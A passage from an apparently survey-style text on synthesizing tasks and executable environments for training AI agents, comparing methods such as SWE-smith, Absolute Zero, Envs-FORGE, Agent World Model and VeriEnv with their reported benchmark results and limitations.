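| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 20,193 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23,348 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 33,247 | 20.6 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 35,824 | 6.0 | 84.1 |

Of the examples that ran, the judging model marked about a third of those written by weaker models as not fitting their requests, compared with only 6% of those written by DeepSeek-V2.

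The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the data, and in June 2024 it ranked sixth on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard with a score of 85.65%. Its base model ranked 45th with 40.41%. Putting the rejected examples back into the training data lowered the scores, especially for a smaller 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scores fell both with examples that had failed to run and with examples that had run but were rejected for their meaning, so both checks helped.

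APIGen covers only requests that the model can answer in one turn, so a call that runs does not also have to leave a database in a particular state. Tasks with several steps need a test of the final result.

### Breaking software that works

Software projects often come with tests. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, used them to create repair tasks from 128 Python repositories. They started with code that passed most of its tests, introduced a bug, and ran the tests again. They kept the bug if at least one previously passing test failed. A language model then wrote a bug report from the change, one of the failing tests and the test output.

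Adding bugs to working code guarantees that a solution exists, because restoring the original code makes the tests pass again. The project's developers wrote the tests before the task existed, so the tests don't reflect the task writer's mistaken assumptions. About half of the attempted bugs broke a test. The method produced 50,137 tasks and cost $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work.

A bug that breaks a test is not necessarily useful for training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of successful repairs of different kinds of bug and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs that people had checked.

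| How the bug arose | Broke a test (%) | Bugs solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A model deliberately changed a function | 56.0 | 5.7 |
| A program made a random change, such as deleting a loop | 40.2 | 8.6 |
| A model rewrote a function from its description | 35.0 | 8.8 |
| A model undid a past change to the project | 33.8 | 9.2 |

The differences among the last three were within the margin of error, but deliberate bugs were clearly less useful, even though they broke tests most often.

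The tests do not show whether the bug report contains enough information, so the researchers checked this separately. Training with model-written reports gave a score of 7.7%, compared with 7.8% for the original human reports. Showing the agent a failing test instead gave 7.3% and taught it to skip reproducing the bug, which is a useful first step when nobody has supplied a test.

For the main result, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of the tasks, then trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 5,016 successful attempts. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. This is distillation, with the tests used to select which of the teacher's attempts went into the training data.

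Scores have since risen well above this. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports 64.0% after training a newer model on a large set of real software changes. It also reports a controlled comparison in which SWE-smith's data gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of tasks from real bug reports. All the SWE-smith tasks can be solved and tested, but they may not resemble the bugs that people report.

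### Programs that supply their own answers

The gap between the request and the test almost disappears when the question is what a program does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write a program $p$ and an input $i$, then ran the program to obtain the output $o = p(i)$. This gives three kinds of task:

- **Deduction.** The model sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
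- **Abduction.** The model sees the program and the output and finds an input. Any input that produces the right output counts, since several may do so.
- **Induction.** The model sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and writes a program. Python tests it on the other half.

For deduction, the stored answer is correct by definition, even if the program is pointless. The method only has to check that the program runs, avoids certain risky packages, and gives the same output twice. Two runs can't rule out randomness, since a program that simulates a coin toss would give the same output twice half the time. Induction is less certain, because different programs can fit the visible examples and nothing checks the description.

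The same model proposes the tasks and solves them, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate on a task, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A task that the solver completes in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, and one that it completes in six scores 0.25. Impossible and trivial tasks score 0. The researchers describe this as favoring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest scores to tasks that the solver almost never completes.

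The process started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on existing programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on tasks that people had selected. Most of the gain came from mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although none of the training tasks were mathematics problems. This shows that a model can improve considerably by training on tasks it invents when execution supplies the answers. But the Python programs need no outside state, so the method does not address the difficulty of writing a request about a particular customer's orders.

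### Adjusting tasks to the current agent

GRPO gets no training signal from a task when every attempt gets the same reward, so even a correct verifier is of little use if the agent always passes or always fails. With eight attempts per task, the chance that all eight get the same result is less than 1% when the agent succeeds half the time, but 43% when it succeeds 90% of the time.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, therefore measure how often the current agent passes each existing task before rewriting it. Their system can make a command-line task harder, make it easier, or change it while keeping the difficulty about the same. It can also keep the same skills (depth) or move to related ones (breadth), which gives six options. The system assumes that each option changes the pass rate by a fixed amount and gives the predicted rate $\tilde p$ the score

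$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde p - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right).$$

Suppose the agent passes a task 90% of the time. A harder task with the same skills has a predicted pass rate of 65% and a score of 0.75. A harder task with related skills has a predicted pass rate of about 74% and a score of 0.49. A task of the same difficulty scores 0.14. The system therefore chooses a harder task with the same skills.

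A language model then rewrites the instruction, data, example solution, tests and software container together. The system keeps the task only if the example solution passes the new tests. To compare ways of rewriting, the researchers used the same procedure with Self-Instruct and other prompts, and trained Qwen3.5-35B on 100 accepted tasks from each. The first two tests in the table are made up of command-line tasks.

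| Source of the training tasks | tb-core (%) | tb-2.0 (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.0 | 23.0 | 73.4 |
| Close variations of existing tasks | 43.2 | 24.1 | 74.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6 | 27.3 | 75.2 |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8 | 25.6 | 75.8 |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2 | 29.4 | 77.1 |

Self-Instruct achieved about 60% of Envs-FORGE's gain on the first two tests, so its way of inventing tasks can still be useful for agents when each task comes with a working environment and a solution that passes. Envs-FORGE also improved three smaller models on tb-core by 6.8 to 8.1 points.

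Its lead over the best alternative was only 1.3 to 2.4 points, and the researchers did not test how much of that came from choosing the difficulty. The changes in pass rate are also guesses that they did not check against the finished tasks. Wu and colleagues note that a passing solution shows only that the parts of a task are consistent with each other. If the same model writes both the solution and the tests and misunderstands the task's purpose, the solution will still pass.

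## Generating the environment together with the tasks

Exploration and execution tests fit tasks to an environment that already exists. A developer can instead have a model invent a task and then build an environment where it is possible. In the small shop, "Return Ana's green teapot" was impossible because the shop had no teapots. A model that generates the shop can add a green teapot to the table of items, record that Ana bought it, and write a tool for returning it.

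In the earlier notation, the starting state $s_0$ and the transition function $T$ were fixed, and the difficulty was finding an instruction $x$ to suit them. Here $x$ comes first, and the model chooses $s_0$ and $T$ so that some sequence of actions reaches the goal. No real customer's orders are at risk, and a program can reset the environment or run many copies at once. However, the generated shop may not work like a real one.

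### Programs and improvised responses

A model can build the environment as code by writing a database and the programs that read and change it. Each tool call runs one of these programs. The same call from the same state normally gives the same result, and a change stays in the database until another call alters it.

Alternatively, a language model can improvise the environment's responses. It receives a description $d$ of the environment, the history $h_t$ of actions and observations, and the agent's latest action $a_t$, and it writes the next observation itself:

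$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t).$$

In the simplest version, a language model writes the environment's responses without a database. If an agent cancels order 103 and asks about it 15 steps later, the model has to infer from the history that the order is canceled. If the model gets each response right 97% of the time, independently, only $0.97^{20}$, or 54%, of 20-step attempts are free of errors. A bug in a program usually affects the same call in the same way each time, so it is easier to find and fix than the model's errors.

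Improvising is also slow, because every step requires another call to a language model. Running the coded environments in *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) took only about a seventh of the measured time in reinforcement learning, and language models accounted for the rest.

### From a scenario to a working shop

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called Agent World Model. Despite its name, it produces environments made of code. GPT-5 writes every part in five stages:

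1. **Scenario.** GPT-5 expands a list of 100 popular websites to 1,000 scenarios, much as Self-Instruct expands a list of tasks. A filter removes services such as news sites, because a model can invent realistic orders and prices more easily than worthwhile articles. A similarity check and a limit on each category reduce repetition.
2. **Tasks.** GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each scenario. One task for an online shop is to search for wireless noise-cancelling headphones, sort them by customer rating, and put the top-rated pair under $200 in the cart.
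3. **Database.** GPT-5 works out which tables the ten tasks require. The headphone task needs products, prices, ratings and a cart. GPT-5 then fills the tables with sample records.
4. **Tools.** GPT-5 first specifies the tools and then writes the code for them. The headphone task needs a way to search and sort products and a way to add one to the cart.
5. **Verification.** For each task, GPT-5 writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt. For the headphones, it could report which product is new in the cart, its price and the quantity.

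The prompt for sample records requires some that match a search and some that don't. The following invented records would suit the headphone task.

| Product | Price | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | $249 | 4.8 |
| Headphones B | $179 | 4.6 |
| Headphones C | $89 | 4.1 |

The correct choice is B. An agent that ignores the price limit would choose A, and one that looks for the lowest price would choose C. If the database contained only B, the task would be feasible but would teach the agent little about following the instruction.

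The pipeline runs each database, set of records and tool program after writing it. If one fails, GPT-5 receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. About 88% of databases and sets of records worked the first time, as did 87% of the tool programs. To save money, the pipeline accepts a database even if up to 10% of its tables or records fail to load.

The finished collection has 1,000 environments, 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. The environments average about 2,000 lines of code each. The reported cost is $57.09 per 100 samples, which would put the whole collection at roughly $570. Specifying the tools was the most expensive stage.

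These tests catch code that crashes, but unlike Self-Challenging Agents, the pipeline does not require a working solution for each task, so a task may be impossible even in an environment built for it. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments, found bugs in 74%, and judged that bugs blocked 14.0% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of the tasks blocked. Depending on the model, between 24% and 28% of the training tasks were never solved during reinforcement learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible.

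### Why the code does not decide alone

The verification program passes its findings to GPT-5, which also reads the record of the attempt and chooses one of four verdicts. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one, and 0 for an agent error or an environment error.

Two of the paper's cases show why it is useful to check both the database and the record of the agent's actions. In one, an agent tried to create a routine and the environment malfunctioned. The database looked the same before and after, so a program that expected a change would have marked the attempt as a failure, but the record showed that the agent had achieved the goal. In the other, a tool error led an agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate instead of the original. Every later call succeeded, so the record alone looked fine, but the database showed that the original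 event had not changed.

The researchers also trained models with each kind of verdict. The table gives scores for the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 is a version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench, and MCP-Universe uses real services for tasks such as navigation and financial analysis.

| Model and source of the verdict | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
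|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, model reading the record | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| 8B, code alone | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| 8B, model with the code's findings | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| 14B, model reading the record | 65.4 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| 14B, code alone | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| 14B, model with the code's findings | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

Combining code with a model worked best throughout, but code alone was not consistently better than a model alone. This fits the evidence that generated verifiers often reject valid solutions.

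The final judge can still be wrong. When GPT-5.1 judged each of 100 attempts five times, pairs of verdicts on the same attempt agreed 95.5% of the time. As with majority voting, this agreement does not show that the verdicts are correct.

### How well the training carries over

In the main experiment, Wang, Xu and colleagues trained on 526 of the environments and compared the results with two alternatives. In one, GPT-5 generated the environment's responses on the fly for the same tasks and tools. The other was EnvScaler, which starts from existing tasks and had produced 191 coded environments. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B.

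| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Improvised environments | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Agent World Model was the only one of the three to improve all three scores. A 4-billion-parameter model got much worse when trained on only ten environments, probably because it overfitted, but performance rose with 100 environments and again with 526.

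The large gain on BFCLv3 may come mostly from learning a format for calling tools. The researchers required every model to list the available tools with one command and call them through another, as in the training environments. In this format, Qwen3-8B scored only 59.6 on one group of simple function calls before training and 80.4 after. Its score on tasks with several turns rose much less, from 43.9 to 45.0.

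A later comparison by another group supports this reading. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and a version of it trained with Agent World Model on BFCL V4, a newer edition. Both models scored 90.2 on those simple calls, and they scored 40.4 and 40.0 respectively overall. On MCP-Mark, which tests work with programs such as GitHub and Notion, both scored 2.4. The trained model kept an advantage on τ²-bench, averaging 34.4 across three domains compared with 26.2. Training in the generated environments therefore seems to have taught some skills that transfer, but fewer than the first set of results suggests.

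### How much to take from the real world

Agent World Model takes little from the real world beyond website names. Other methods start with more detailed material.

| Method | Material from the real world | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks |
| AutoForge | descriptions of tools | 10 environments, 1,078 tasks |
| Agent-World | tool and product documents, data from the web | 1,978 environments, 19,822 tools |
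| Skill2Env | published instructions for agents, some real files | 2,963 tasks |
| VeriEnv | screenshots of websites | 149 websites, 7,400 tasks |

AutoForge starts with written descriptions of tools. A model infers what the database must store and writes code for each tool. A program then links tools whose outputs can be inputs to others, and follows random paths through the links to get sequences of tool calls. Language models merge these sequences and add reasoning steps, such as totaling a list of prices. Finally, a model fills the database and writes a matching task.

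The program runs the sequence and saves the final state. An attempt succeeds only if it ends in exactly that state. In the small shop, the saved state for "Cancel Ana's lamp order" would include the extra lamp in stock, so this check would avoid the earlier strict verifier's mistake. It could still reject a correct attempt over a harmless difference, such as a differently worded note.

Cai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on only ten environments, and its τ²-bench scores rose from 58.8 to 74.8 for retail, 58.0 to 62.0 for airlines and 26.3 to 76.3 for telecoms. They consider this benchmark close to the training tasks. The model also improved on the Chinese version of ACEBench, where the tools, format and language were all new to it.

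Agent-World also uses real data. Its topics come from the specifications of existing tool servers, tool documentation, and product requirements from various industries. For each topic, an agent searches the web and turns what it finds into a database. Another agent writes tools and tests for them. A tool needs to pass only slightly more than half of its tests, so some faulty tools probably remain. The check on tasks is stricter, since an agent must solve each one at least twice in five attempts.

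In tests by Dong and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Agent-World model scored 51.4 on BFCL V4 and 8.9 on MCP-Mark, well above Qwen3-8B's 40.4 and 2.4. They report a τ²-bench average of 61.8, although the three domain scores average 54.6. Both are far above Qwen3-8B's 26.2.

Some of these gains come from distillation, because the model trained on 40,000 trajectories from a version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 before reinforcement learning. The gains therefore do not isolate the value of real data. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of environments from none to 1,978 raised the average over four groups of tasks from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500 environments.

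*Skill2Env* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with *skills*, which are folders of instructions for agents, sometimes with scripts and templates. The researchers downloaded more than 47,000 public skills and kept about 3,000. A skill might explain how to process documents without including a specific task, so a model plans one, such as reconciling documents that contradict each other, and then creates the files for it, using some real outside material.

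The plan also uses a list of 100 ways to make a task difficult, such as scattering the necessary facts across several files. If a test agent scores above 0.7 out of 1, the system makes the task harder and rebuilds the environment to match. On 500 tasks that went through two rounds of this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of perfect scores fell from 48.4% to 15.4%.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 1,500 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's best attempts, and its average on seven benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 45.0. Because a stronger model supplied the attempts, this gain also combines the effects of the environments and of distillation. Comparing the rounds shows the tasks' contribution more clearly, since each used 500 attempts by the same teacher. The average was 40.6 with the original tasks, 42.5 after one round of hardening and 42.9 after two.

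*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, a method for copying specific websites. A coding agent sees screenshots of a site and writes a working imitation with its own database, then uses it in a browser and fixes the bugs it finds. On average, each copy took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60. Agents can sign up and submit forms on the copy without affecting anyone. NNetNav had to forbid these actions on live sites.

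Four graduate students tested samples of the sites and tasks. About 90% of the functions worked, and 90% of the tasks were possible, but the automatic check was right only 76% of the time. The most common problem was that resetting a site could fill it with different random data. For example, one task is to find the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio. If a reset changes the listings, the stored answer no longer matches the site.

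The coding agent also failed to produce usable copies of 39 of 136 websites. Sites built around documents or videos are particularly hard to copy, although placeholder files can replace the originals.

Developers of large models also use generated environments. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek built thousands of executable environments to train its V3.2 model for general agent work. DeepSeek released neither the environments nor the pipeline that made them, so outside researchers can't check how many of the tasks were feasible or how closely the environments resemble real services.

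### Environments that a model improvises

An improvised environment needs no code, which makes it attractive for systems that are hard to rebuild. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Ruoyao Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) examined the idea. Wang, Xu and colleagues cite it on the problem of hallucinated state changes, which are changes that the real environment would not make.

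Their comparison suggests that such errors can weaken training. With the same tasks and tools, training the 14-billion-parameter model in improvised environments lowered its τ²-bench score from 36.7 to 31.4, while training it in coded ones raised the score to 39.0. Improvised environments did, however, raise the model's BFCLv3 score from 61.3 to 67.7.

Part of a coded environment may also be improvised, because a language model often plays the customer. AutoForge uses another model to find training attempts in which the simulated customer made a mistake, and excludes them. Such mistakes can lower an agent's score. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the customer in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the same agent's score rose from 76.3 to 90.4.

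Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the improvising model more to work with. Their method, Trace2Env, is for cases where the original environment is unavailable but records of past interactions with it survive. It has two stages:

1. A model reads the records and compiles a *worldbook*. This contains the available actions, the kinds of facts that can change, rules inferred from repeated behavior, and examples from the records. If an action succeeded in one record and failed in another, the comparison may reveal a condition that the action requires.
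2. A second model plays the environment. For each action, it consults the worldbook and proposes both a response and any lasting changes. A program checks the changes against the inferred rules and saves them for later steps.

The saved state matters when an action has no visible result. Deleting report.txt may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file has to produce an error. A model that only imitates past responses could easily print the deleted file's contents.

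Long and colleagues compared the simulation with reality by having an agent complete tasks in the simulated environment and then replaying its actions in the real one. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, and SciWorld is one about science experiments. In direct prompting, the model simulating the environment receives only the history and a description of the environment.

| Environment and method | Success in the real environment (%) | Success in the simulation (%) | Success when replayed in the real environment (%) |
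|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, direct prompting | 93 | 97 | 3 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93 | 88 | 85 |
| SciWorld, direct prompting | 85 | 92.5 | 45 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85 | 87.5 | 60 |

With direct prompting, the agent succeeded more often in the simulation than in the real game, but almost none of its ALFWorld solutions worked when replayed in the real game. In one attempt, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command "put", but the real game requires "move". The directly prompted model reported success and stayed consistent with that mistake for the rest of the attempt. Trace2Env correctly left the box in the agent's inventory, and the agent later found the right command.

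Replaying a fixed list of actions is a severe test, because an agent in the real game would see that "put" had failed and could try something else. The 3% therefore doesn't predict how an agent trained in the simulation would perform. The experiment measured only how faithful the simulations were, without training any agents in them. But it shows that success inside a generated environment can be almost unrelated to success outside it.

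### Consistent and still wrong

Code keeps an environment consistent, but the rules it implements can still be wrong. Suppose a model generates a version of the small shop and omits the rule against canceling shipped orders. The task "Cancel Ben's lamp order" then passes every test even if the lamp has shipped, because the order exists, the tool cancels it, and the verifier confirms the cancellation. An agent trained in this environment could learn to promise cancellations without checking whether an order has shipped.

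A successful run proves that some actions reach the goal under the generated transition function $\hat{T}$. It proves the same for the real transition function $T$ only if the two functions agree at every step of that run. More tests generated by the same model may miss the same errors.

Agent World Model leaves out some of these rules by design. Its prompt for generating tools forbids error handling and any validation beyond data types, which makes it harder for a tool to reject an order for business reasons. Its tasks also assume the user is already logged in, so agents get little practice respecting access limits.

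Because the tasks are all meant to be possible, agents also get little practice in recognizing when to stop. In BFCLv3's hallucination category, declining to call a tool can be the right response. Training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score there from 76.4 to 70.8, although the scores of the other two sizes barely changed. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to a reward rule that encourages tool use and penalizes refusals.

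Starting from real documents and data should reduce these mismatches, but it doesn't remove them. On MCP-Mark, Agent-World's 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.1% on Postgres database tasks, compared with 4.8% for Qwen3-8B, and 13.3% on file tasks, compared with 3.3%. It scored only about 4 points higher than Qwen3-8B on GitHub and Notion tasks, and no higher on browser tasks. Agent-World's environments are made of databases and files, so the skills may transfer best to similar systems. However, each score appears to be based on a small number of tasks, so this pattern is only suggestive.

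VeriEnv provides a more direct test, because Chae and colleagues trained agents only on copied websites and tested some of them on live ones. They trained two small models on the models' own successful attempts at 97 sites, leaving out any site that appeared in the tests. The tests included WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, and Mind2Web-Online, which uses live websites.

| Model | WebArena-Lite (%) | Mind2Web-Online (%) |
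|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on copies | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, trained on copies | 12.7 | 24.6 |

Both models improved on both tests, and distillation can't explain the gains because the models learned from their own attempts. Despite the faulty checks, the copies were evidently close enough to real websites for the models to learn useful skills. Websites may be a favorable case, since they resemble one another and a screenshot shows much of how a page works. But a screenshot doesn't show rules that apply only after a user submits something, such as when a shop refuses a cancellation.
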